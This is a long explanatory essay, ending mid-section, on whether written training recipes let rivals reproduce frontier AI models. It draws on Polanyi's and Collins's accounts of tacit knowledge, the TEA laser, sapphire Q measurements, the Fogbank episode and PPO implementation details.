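# Tacit engineering knowledge and the limits of written recipes for training frontier AI models

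## What is tacit knowledge, and what does a training recipe contain?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people can pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into words, formulas or diagrams. Cycling is the stock example, because most people can learn it but hardly anyone can explain how they stay upright. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in the mid-twentieth century. Sociologists of science later used it to explain why good laboratories had trouble copying lasers and measurements that others had already published.

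A similar question arises in artificial intelligence. A few companies train the strongest AI models as closed laboratories, meaning they publish neither the trained models nor the full method. Suppose one of them published everything its staff could write down: the data, the code, the settings, the order of the stages and the reasons for each choice. Could a competent rival with the same computers then train an equal model? If so, the part of the company's lead that comes from knowledge depends on secrecy, and a single leak could end it. If not, part of the lead depends on what its staff know but can't write down, and the rival would need time, failed attempts or some of those people to catch up.

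### How engineers train a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text, split into word fragments called tokens, and returns a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first stage, a program runs the model over trillions of tokens and compares each prediction with the token that actually came next. The loss measures the error, and for a single token it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss.

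Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose and training does not adjust, such as the number of layers in the model, the amount of text per batch, and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. The training program periodically saves a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint, so that the team can restart after a crash or return to a point before something went wrong.

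*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes these pieces for a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters. The team pretrained the models on 8,000-token sequences from web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual sources, including about 10 trillion synthetic (machine-generated) tokens. In all runs but one, it held the learning rate constant to the end and averaged the final checkpoints, which had the same effect as the more common practice of lowering the rate.

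The next stage, midtraining, prepares the pretrained model for the specialised work that follows. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at the chip company NVIDIA. The team trained on hundreds of billions of tokens in very long sequences. Most of the data was natural software-engineering material such as code repositories, commit histories and build logs, and a small share was records of AI agents at work. The paper also says that all frontier models now include midtraining and that developers have published little about how they do it.

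Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, describes the sequence that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its reasoning model R1: a small round of supervised fine-tuning on selected long solutions, large-scale reinforcement learning, a second round of fine-tuning on the best outputs from the model so far, and more reinforcement learning. The developers of Qwen3, another Chinese model, reported much the same order but used different names for the steps.

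Engineers choose among options at every stage by running ablations. They train two models that differ in one respect, usually small ones to save computation, and compare the results. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes at length how the company, which hosts open models and data, trains models such as SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens of text. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the team ran most of its ablations on a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens. One found that a less resource-intensive form of attention (the component that relates tokens to one another) matched the standard form. Computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so each such test used about a seven-hundredth of the computation of the final run. The engineers still had to judge which results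 from the small model would hold for the large one.

### What a technical report states and what it leaves out

A training recipe is the written account of how a model was made. When a developer publishes one alongside a model, it usually gives the architecture, the number of parameters and tokens, the broad make-up of the data, the main hyperparameters, the order of the training stages and many benchmark scores. Some teams also include ablations and code.

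At a coarse level, these recipes now look alike. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image-generation models, compared ten technical reports from April 2025 to April 2026 and found the same four-stage sequence in all of them. It concludes that a newcomer no longer has to discover a recipe, only execute the common one well, and that the remaining differences are in areas such as caption quality, data filters and how teams merge specialised checkpoints. The survey covers only image models, and it can find convergence only in what developers choose to publish. Even if its conclusion holds, a newcomer's success still depends heavily on execution, which is what reports cover worst.

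Hugging Face says in its playbook that published reports show only what worked and make each decision look obvious in hindsight. It says they leave out the late-night debugging of the code that feeds data to the model, the sudden jumps in the loss, and a subtle bug in how the software split the model across processors. Lewis Tunstall goes further in the abstract for his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, claiming that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. His wording follows the playbook closely, so the two are best treated as one source. Both come from people who trained models in the open, at a scale well below the frontier, and who had a guide to promote.

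But some items on this list can be written down. Polished reports left out the processor bug, yet Hugging Face wrote it up once it had decided to. Singhal and colleagues also reported that a model's scores straight after midtraining did not reliably predict how good it would be after post-training, so they judged each data mixture by first giving the model a short, fixed round of fine-tuning. A rival who copied their data but judged his own variations by the early scores could be badly misled, and one sentence is enough to warn him. Gaps in reports therefore tell us little, by themselves, about what *could* be in them.

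### Polanyi on attending and relying

Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he distinguished two ways of knowing a thing: attending to it, which he called focal, and relying on it while attending to something else, which he called subsidiary. A blind man exploring with a stick attends to the object at its tip. He relies on the jerks of the handle against his palm, and with practice he stops noticing them as jerks. A pianist who turns his attention to his fingers may find that he can no longer play. Skills are therefore hard to put into words because people must rely on the particulars without attending to them.

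Polanyi thought that much expert perception is tacit. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see anything in an X-ray of a lung, and people can recognise a face among a million without being able to say which features they recognise it by. British police gave witnesses a slide file of 550 eyes, lips and chins to help them describe a suspect, but the composite picture was only one clue among others.

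What about simply finding out the particulars and writing them down? Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, answered with the physics of the bicycle. A rider who tilts by an angle $\alpha$ at speed $v$ must steer into a curve, towards the side of the tilt, whose radius $r$ satisfies

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}.$$

The formula for balancing a bicycle is correct, but no one has ever learned to cycle from it. Polanyi concluded that such knowledge doesn't help a learner unless he also knows it tacitly. An engineer programming a self-balancing bicycle would find the formula useful, however, which suggests that its usefulness depends on who or what is using it. Polanyi also accepted that studies of motion can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and that a manual can help. A learner driver starts with the printed instructions and thinks about them less as he practises.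 But Polanyi argued that people had the skill before anyone analysed it, and that the analysis leaves out the knack of combining the acts.

From there he concluded that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", because even a plain statement needs someone to understand it, and understanding is tacit. He may be right, but this applies to every written statement, so we can't use it to judge whether training a frontier model depends more on unwritten skill than baking a sponge cake does.

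### The regress argument

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a similar point more formally in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position. Another maxim about when to apply the others would not help, because he would need to know how to apply that one too.

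Ryle took the pattern partly from Lewis Carroll's humorous 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He does not accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant a rule (C): if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and has Achilles write it down, but still does not accept Z, because he has not yet granted (D): if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. They continue this way for months, and the notebook reaches a thousand and one steps.

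Training recipes are incomplete in the same way. For example, a recipe might say "go back to an earlier checkpoint if the loss becomes unstable". A newcomer has to decide what counts as unstable. The writer can add a numerical threshold, but the newcomer then has to decide whether a brief jump on a batch of odd text should count. The writer can add a rule about odd text too, but at some point the instructions end and the reader has to be able to act without them. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, uses the example of a screwdriver to argue that people must exercise at least some skills without instructions, because if every skill needed a set of instructions, using those instructions would need another set.

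Philosophers dispute how much more than this the argument establishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* records the reply that people often act on what they know without first considering it. Someone leaving a room can turn the knob and push the door without first contemplating facts about knobs, so the regress never starts. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, objects that this only relocates the difficulty. She argues that people follow recipes and rules well or badly and master this by practice, and that positing an automatic mental mechanism that applies the knowledge correctly leaves its success unexplained. The dispute hardly matters for training models, because both sides can agree that a person may accept every relevant sentence and still fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia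 of Philosophy gives the example of someone who watches a swimmer, correctly believes the instructor's remark "that is a way in which you could swim too", and would still drown.

The regress applies just as much to assembling a flat-pack bookcase, so it does not show that the knowledge left out of written instructions is extensive, rare or hard to acquire. Ryle himself thought written principles help learners, even though being able to cite them does not make someone a chef. He thought people can extract such principles from a practice once others are good at it, as the Victorian cookery writer Mrs Beeton did.

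In a reply to Ryle summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carlotta Pavese compares practical knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations that the system can already perform. This suggests that a written recipe is sufficient for readers who can already do each of its steps. The same report may therefore be enough for a rival laboratory that has completed ten training runs, but not for a physics department with a cluster of processors. Code requires less skill from the reader, because a machine can execute it even if nobody in the building understands it. People still have to judge what to run and what to do when the results look wrong.

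### Five kinds of tacit knowledge, and which of them resist writing

The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent years among physicists building gravitational-wave detectors, wanted a definition of tacit knowledge that he could apply to real laboratories. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) counts knowledge as tacit if scientists can pass it on through personal contact but cannot, or do not, set it out in formulas, diagrams, or verbal descriptions and instructions. This definition is much broader than Polanyi's because it includes knowledge that scientists could put into words but haven't. Collins distinguishes at least five kinds. The everyday examples below are new, except the last, which is his.

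| Kind | Why it is not in the text | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The holder keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | A baker gives a neighbour the bread recipe without the trick that makes the crust |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not realise that a detail needs saying, and the learner does not know to ask | A cook who has rinsed rice all her life tells a friend just to boil it |
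| Ostensive | Pointing, showing or feeling conveys what words and pictures cannot | How far a ripe pear gives under the thumb |
| Unrecognized | The expert does not know that the practice matters | A gardener waters at dusk because she works all day, and never suspects that this saves her seedlings |
| Uncognized or uncognizable | People do it without knowing how they do it | Speaking one's native language grammatically |

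Concealed knowledge is tacit in name only, and Collins himself says it is not very interesting as a philosophical category. The two parties can resolve mismatched salience by watching each other work. Unrecognized knowledge can be written down once the science improves and someone works out what mattered, such as watering at dusk. Ostensive knowledge is hard to put in writing, but a demonstration can convey it.

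Only the fifth kind involves a disagreement of principle. Reductionists expect physics and chemistry to explain all human abilities one day, which would make this kind part of the fourth. Others hold that abilities like language are irreducibly social and that no account of the brain will capture them. Collins leaves the question open because, either way, science keeps producing new experiments that nobody fully understands at first, and until someone does, people can learn some of the skill only from each other.

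Collins's later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorts tacit knowledge by why it is tacit. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit because of how people deal with one another, such as when they keep secrets, misjudge what a listener needs, or don't bother to spell something out. Most of the first four kinds belong in this group. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work, and research could in principle describe it. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the living rules of a language, belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by taking part in that society. Collins knows of no way to make it explicit. Kiesling, in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, quotes Collins's complaint that Polanyi had made the subject seem more mysterious than it is.

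*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins's scheme uses strings (physical patterns of marks, rather than meaningful words or signs) as the test of what is explicit, and so confuses knowledge with the things it is about. It is safer to call knowledge explicit when it is recorded in text, formulas, drawings or code that a competent stranger can use. The blog Commoncog makes a different criticism. It expects some relational knowledge to stay tacit for good, even though it could in principle be written down, and this seems right.

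An engineer who says that some part of training "cannot be written down" may therefore mean that nobody has bothered or been allowed to write it down, that nobody yet knows which of the team's habits matter, or that no text could ever convey it. Somatic knowledge can hardly matter much in work that people do by typing and reading screens. If some part can't be conveyed in text, it is more likely to be collective, such as a team's shared sense of which results to trust, and no one has shown how big that part is.

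If a closed laboratory published everything it could, it would reveal its concealed knowledge immediately. The first version would still omit details that the staff didn't realise outsiders needed, a problem called mismatched salience, but this gap would shrink as outsiders sent in questions. The document would also omit knowledge the staff didn't recognise they had, and a rival would have to find it by experiment or by hiring someone who used it out of habit.

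## What happened when experts tried to copy technical work from documents?

Sociologists have studied several groups of experts who tried to reproduce technical work that others had done and documented. They had suitable training and equipment, so when they failed, it is reasonable to suspect that the documents left something out. The best-known case concerns a laser.

### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s, many laboratories were trying to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. A laser needs an even electric discharge, but at higher pressures the current tends to jump through the gas in an arc. Early in 1970, when no one else had got beyond about half an atmosphere, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a laser that worked at full atmospheric pressure. Its engineers sent the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to build up. It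 became known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". The laboratory had first run one in 1968 but kept it secret until the announcement.

The laser cost only £500 to £2,000 to build, mostly for mirrors and for instruments that any laser laboratory would own. Someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the announcement and before anyone was selling the device, he located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one, by asking each laboratory for the names of others. To check that he had missed nobody, he sent a questionnaire to every British physics department, which turned up three laboratories, went through research grant applications, which turned up four, and searched for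 papers that cited the original work, which turned up one. He already had all of them. He interviewed members of each laboratory at length, usually with a tour of the equipment, and later visited the five North American laboratories through which the technique had come.

Success was easy to recognise. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

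No one Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several people had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded after the Canadians had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins mapped twelve such transfers, and in four of them someone had moved to the source laboratory for a time, for example on a fellowship or a student placement. Many teams still failed after a visit and had to telephone or go back.

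Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself. These are only two anecdotes, but they are informative because such a person is like a document that can answer questions. Every laboratory that succeeded in teaching another had a working laser.

### Details that nobody knew were important

One of the missing details was inductance, the tendency of a circuit to resist changes in its current. A TEA laser stores electric charge in a capacitor and releases it suddenly through the gas. If the capacitor has capacitance $C$, the path to the electrode has inductance $L$, and the resistance is small, the current peaks after a time

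$$t \approx \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{LC}.$$

As Collins explained to Physics Today, people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, and the lead from there to the top electrode was then too long for the laser to work. A longer wire has more inductance, and quadrupling the inductance doubles the discharge time, which gives an arc more chance to form. People who had visited a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, because they had seen one. The length of a line on a circuit diagram doesn't represent the length of the wire, so even an accurate diagram could not have shown the others that the lead had to be short.

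In a related example from the 1974 article, a scientist from the Canadian laboratory looked at another group's successful laser and realised that it depended on the inductance of the transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. He said he noticed this only because of his previous experience.

The electrodes caused the opposite problem, because the instructions were too demanding. One later design used electrodes with a special curved profile. The laboratory that developed it gave others the equations for the curve and the impression that machinists had to follow it very closely. One laboratory could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both succeeded completely. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking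 to each other.

The builders did not fully understand the laser. One of its developers had four conflicting theories of how the later version worked. A British group that came late to the field built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy failed. The group could not find out why and gave up.

### What the laboratories withheld

Some of the gaps in the articles were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins scientists publish enough to show that they have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Some of the British scientists thought the early articles would have misled a builder more than they helped. Collins concluded that their authors had written them almost entirely to claim priority.

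Some scientists also withheld information from visitors. Nobody reported an outright refusal of a visit, and scientists at nearly every laboratory first told Collins that anyone could come and look around. But some hosts showed only part of the apparatus, and others only answered the questions they were asked. They admitted this only when Collins pressed them with detailed technical questions, and one said he had always told the truth, but not the whole truth.

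Competition explains most of this. Small university laboratories worried that larger ones would pick up their ideas and get ahead. Even after Collins told them who else in Britain was building the laser, they did not contact one another. But a government defence laboratory that he calls Grimbledon helped most of the others, because it was so far ahead that it had little to lose.

A completely candid host would have shown his visitors the whole apparatus and told them every trick he knew. He still could not have told them about the transformer or the banister rail, because he did not know about those himself. Withholding and ignorance also make each other worse, because a host who only answers questions gives away very little to a visitor who does not know to ask about the length of a lead.

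It is hard to say how much concealment and ignorance each contributed, partly because Collins's own accounts differ. In 1974 he wrote that the journal articles seemed to have "no significant information content", but in 2021 he told Physics Today that they had held very good information about how to build the laser. The earlier account is probably more reliable because he wrote it within a few years of the interviews. But it also weakens the study's best-known finding. If the articles contained so little information, people's failure to build lasers from them is mostly evidence of concealment, and the evidence for ignorance has to come from examples such as the transformer and the electrodes.

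### The sapphire measurements

Collins later studied one transfer more closely, in an experiment where success was much harder to recognise. A crystal rings like a bell when something sets it vibrating, and its quality factor, $Q$, measures how slowly the ringing dies away:

$$Q = \pi f \tau,$$

where $f$ is the frequency and $\tau$ is the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. Physicists who were planning new gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high $Q$, because these would add less noise. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried to match the Russian results, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had reached even 100 million.

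The small crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the vibration takes about 37 minutes to halve if $Q$ is 400 million, and about 9 minutes if it is 100 million. (Collins writes of ringing times of tens of years, but this must be a slip, since he also says that a good measurement takes about 20 minutes.)

The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and watches the vibration fade with a laser. Some of the energy leaks into the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air, and these losses add up:

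$$\frac{1}{Q_{\text{measured}}} = \frac{1}{Q_{\text{crystal}}} + \frac{1}{Q_{\text{thread}}} + \frac{1}{Q_{\text{clamp}}} + \frac{1}{Q_{\text{air}}}.$$

Suppose the crystal has a $Q$ of 400 million, and losses in the thread alone would limit the reading to 100 million. The experimenter then measures 80 million at best. Mistakes almost always lower the reading, and someone who gets a low number can't tell whether to blame the crystal or the set-up. Some Western physicists also had reason to suspect the crystals, because they thought the Russians had special ones developed for military use. The Moscow team did nothing to correct them.

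In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high $Q$ measurement. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty different suspensions for it without success. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. He came back in June 1999 with another piece, and after a further week of work they measured a $Q$ of over 100 million. They then got a similar result from a crystal grown in America. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurements at Stanford with no Russian present.

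The table compares how the two groups worked.

| | Glasgow before the visits | Checkhov's practice | Why it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Was tempted to accept a value that came up several times in a morning | Changed the set-up by tiny amounts for days before believing a value | The same loss can produce the same low reading every time |
| Vacuum | Pumped for about two and a half hours before each measurement | Pumped for half as long and saved the best vacuum for the final run | It left time for more runs |
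| Length of thread | About as long as in a full-scale detector | As short as possible | A short thread is less likely to vibrate at the crystal's frequency and drain its energy |
| Material | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk, with polished tungsten for a final run | Silk tolerates a less exact clamp, though tungsten can give a higher reading |
| Grease | A laboratory grease | Pork fat, or grease from his own skin | It reduces friction between thread and crystal |

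Some of this was already in print. In a book published in English in 1985, Braginsky and two colleagues wrote that a fatty film such as pork fat was important where the thread touched the crystal. They also included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken the drawing as schematic, much as the laser builders did with the circuit diagram. Readers had no way of knowing how much care the grease and the thread's length each deserved.

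The amount of grease was harder to convey. The thread wobbled if it had too much and stuck and slipped if it had too little. One Glasgow physicist judged the amount by the band of grease left on the crystal. He could say that a band looked slightly thin, but he couldn't give a figure. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear instead. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that it worked only for people with the right kind of skin, so their notebooks recorded whose grease was on each thread.

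Collins thought the visits passed on a mixture of the first four of his five kinds of tacit knowledge. He found no transfer of the fifth, the things people do without knowing how they do them, because both groups already shared the language of physics. Staff at rival AI companies have at least as much in common, so a visit could probably supply the kinds of knowledge they lack.

Collins thinks the visits also gave the Glasgow group confidence. After a few days in Moscow they believed the Russian results, although they had not seen a high reading, and this belief kept them going through months of failure. A team that doubts a result will give up sooner, so Collins wants papers to report how hard a result was to get.

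The twenty-year gap exaggerates how hard the skill was to learn. Western groups had been trying for only some of that time, and Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. The three weeks of failure in Glasgow are also weak evidence of missing skill, because the crystal was not as good as the group had been told. When the group succeeded, it had a better crystal and an expert present. The later results with American sapphire, including those at Stanford, are more convincing because they show that the technique did not depend on Russian crystals and that others could eventually use it without the Russians.

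### Nuclear weapons design and Fogbank

A national weapons programme can afford to keep far better records than a university physics group, but MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge is crucial there too. They drew on the history of how nuclear weapons developed and spread, and on designers' recollections. They concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would have been "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. Anyone who later resumed the work would be partly reinventing it, not simply copying it.

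The two sociologists wrote in The Independent that physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project first expected producing the nuclear material to be the hard part and designing the bomb to be easy. For that reason, Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

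This is good evidence that theory alone was not enough, but it does not establish that the missing part was tacit. Those thousands of people presumably also produced drawings, calculations and test results, which would have saved work for anyone who obtained them. The sociologists' definition of tacit knowledge, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, is also as broad as Collins's, so it includes knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been.

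After the United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, MacKenzie and Spinardi asked whether written knowledge would be enough once the designers with testing experience were gone. A partial test came in the 2000s, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed to make a classified material called Fogbank again after a gap of more than a decade.

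The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in March 2009 that the NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. The NNSA had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s, almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and it had dismantled the production plant, apart from a small pilot plant. In 2000 the NNSA considered a substitute that would be easier to make, but rejected it because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. The NNSA had already warned, in a report on an earlier programme, that such assumptions were often wrong.

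In March 2007, the agency discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It made the material a priority across its laboratories and plants, but still delivered the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, including $22 million spent solving the production problems.

Los Alamos published its own account in 2009, which TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays. According to that account, staff reconstructed the Fogbank process from historical records and built a new plant to modern standards, but the new material came out purer than the old. One of the old impurities was essential, and staff had to change the process to keep it. A 2016 MSDN Magazine column about forgotten software links the trouble to modern cleaning methods and says that engineers struggled for months to understand it.

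The original team seems not to have recognised that the impurity was important, so better notes and interviews with retired staff might not have helped. The old plant would have kept making good Fogbank as long as nobody changed anything, whether or not anyone knew why it worked. The danger came when engineers replaced the equipment and improved a step that looked unimportant.

Others have disputed that the agency lost any knowledge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces a statement in which the agency denied forgetting the recipe. The agency said it had faced the normal difficulties of starting complex production, though it conceded that retirements had made the task harder. The Center itself blamed poor planning at least as much as the loss of trained staff. In *Curating the Stockpile*, the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico concluded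 from the Los Alamos account that production had only needed some renewed emphasis.

All of these organisations had something at stake. The agency wanted to look competent, and its critics opposed using Fogbank as an argument for new weapons and facilities. GAO's findings partly support the critics. The agency opened the new plant about a year late and made too little use of the pilot plant, and GAO noted that the late opening matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. Poor management explains much of why the agency ran out of time, but not why a process rebuilt from the records produced unusable material.

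Fogbank is poor evidence about what thorough documentation can do, because the records were thin. It better indicates how long it takes to recover an unrecognised detail. The agency found the problem in March 2007 and says it began making good material in the spring of 2008, about a year later, even though it had money, laboratories and samples of the original to compare with its own.

Specialists still take the loss of such knowledge seriously. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament hard to reverse. A Los Alamos National Laboratory magazine (2026) describes a division that preserves, protects and passes on knowledge for the weapons programmes.

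### How far the cases generalise

Collins warned that his laser builders were not typical of scientists and probably suited his argument unusually well. The field was new, so they had not learned the necessary skills in their training, and the work was experimental, so the skills showed up in visible objects. Training frontier models is also new and experimental, so the laser is a better comparison for it than an established science would be. A more worrying bias is that sociologists choose cases where copying was difficult, because there is little to write about when someone follows a published method and it works. The cases are evidence that experts can fail to copy work from documents, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

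The documents also improved. By 1974, a journal had published an unusually detailed article on building one version of the laser, with scale drawings, coordinates, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American university group was trying to follow it, but Collins did not yet know the outcome. The group had begun by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, it decided to use graphite electrodes instead of aluminium ones and to contract out the machining. Even the best document left a question that only an experienced builder could answer, although the answer would probably have fitted in a sentence or two.

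A team that only wants to use a technology often doesn't need to know how to make it, and by then laboratories could buy the laser instead of building it. Two Canadian firms had bought the rights to manufacture versions of it, and the laboratories that sold the rights gave the firms engineers' drawings and continuing advice. One British laboratory that had failed to build a laser bought one.

Laboratories can also reinvent a technique independently. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser, although the simpler version seems not to have occurred to them. Collins records that in July 1999, a month after the success in Glasgow, an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had independently matched the Moscow sapphire results using tungsten wire. Tacit knowledge therefore protects a lead only until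 a capable rival works out the answer for itself.

The philosopher Stephen Turner raised a more basic objection in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), which Collins cites as a critique of the whole idea of tacit knowledge. Turner doubts that members of a group act alike because they share a hidden body of tacit knowledge. A learner sees only what other people do and say, so it is unclear how the same hidden knowledge could pass from one person to another. Two people can also perform equally well for different reasons. Turner prefers to speak of habits that each person builds up from their own experience.

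The evidence from the laboratories fits Turner's view quite well. Successful groups built lasers of different designs and disagreed about why they worked, and the physicists in Glasgow each had to find out whether their own skin would work. None of this requires a shared store of knowledge. Collins goes further than his evidence when he says that a laser builder was "part of a small scientific culture". But his practical finding still holds. A visitor learns more by working beside his host than by reading the host's article, whether he absorbs the host's knowledge or develops a similar habit of his own.

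Complete training code includes details that written instructions for a laser or crystal can leave out. Someone who works from a circuit diagram has to choose the length of each lead, and he can choose wrongly without knowing that he has made a choice. A company that obtains a rival's complete training code gets every setting, including those whose importance nobody has recognised. With the same hardware and data, it would not need to know why the settings work. If it changed something, however, it could, like the Fogbank engineers, remove a detail that the original team had unknowingly relied on.

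## Why can teams follow the same training recipe and get different results?

Every training recipe leaves some choices to the reader. Most of these choices are harmless, but sometimes two teams follow the same recipe and one ends up with a much worse model. A recipe underdetermines a training run when different ways of following it give materially different results.

To make this exact, let $T$ be the text of a recipe and $P(T)$ the set of procedures that comply with it. Two runs of one procedure can differ by luck, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random, so let $s(p)$ be the average score of procedure $p$ over many runs. The spread of the recipe is

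$$\Delta(T) = \max_{p \in P(T)} s(p) - \min_{p \in P(T)} s(p).$$

The recipe underdetermines the run if $\Delta(T)$ is bigger than the smallest difference that matters for the reader's purpose.

$P(T)$ should contain only the procedures that a particular reader might sensibly choose. If it included everything the text doesn't rule out, almost every recipe would seem inadequate, because few recipes rule out bad choices such as feeding in the data in alphabetical order. The same report might have a spread of 20 points for a newcomer and 2 points for a team that has trained ten models, since the experienced team would never consider most of the bad options.

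### What a search costs

A recipe might leave ten choices open, such as how quickly to raise the learning rate at the start and what to do with answers that run over the length limit. If each choice has three values that look plausible to a newcomer, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ different procedures that fit the written recipe.

The newcomer can save runs by picking a starting point and changing one choice at a time. Each of the ten choices has two alternatives to test, so this takes $1 + 10 \times 2 = 21$ runs. It works if the choices don't affect one another. But suppose the starting point scores 30, and it scores 28 with a larger batch, 27 with a higher learning rate, and 45 with both. The newcomer would reject both changes after testing them separately and never try them together.

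Experience reduces the number of combinations a team has to test. An engineer who has trained similar models may already know the right values for seven of the ten choices, so she can try every combination of the other three.

| Search | Runs | Cost at $10,000 a run | Cost at $1 million a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 21 | $210,000 | $21 million |
| Every combination of ten choices | 59,049 | $590 million | $59 billion |
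| Every combination of three choices | 27 | $270,000 | $27 million |

No sensible team would pay for the middle row, because it could try combinations at random until it found one that was good enough. If one in a hundred is good enough, that will take about 100 runs on average, or $1 million at the lower price. So the value of experience depends on how rare the good combinations are, whether a cheap, small run gives the same answer as a full-sized one, and whether the experienced engineer is right about the seven choices she didn't test.

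### The unwritten details of PPO

The best early evidence comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017 that developers later used on language models. A policy is the model that chooses the next action, and PPO tries to stop any single update from changing the policy too much. It looks at the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}$$

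between the probabilities that the new and old policies give to an action $a$. Once an update has pushed the ratio beyond a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm gives no further credit for pushing it in that direction. This is called clipping, and people widely believed it was the reason PPO did better than its predecessor, TRPO, which limits the updates with a more expensive calculation.

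In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine features in the standard PPO code that the original PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code rescaled the rewards, cut off extreme inputs, and started the network from a special kind of random values. They trained simulated robots to move using PPO and a second algorithm, TRPO, each with and without such features, and trained at least 80 robots for each estimate.

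On the one-legged hopping robot, plain TRPO scored 2,043 and plain PPO 2,142. With the extra features, they scored 2,466 and 2,513. Adding the features to TRPO raised its score about four times as much as switching to plain PPO did. On the humanoid robot, with the features, TRPO scored 1,030 and PPO 806. A version of PPO with the features but without clipping also beat plain PPO, which uses clipping, on all three robots.

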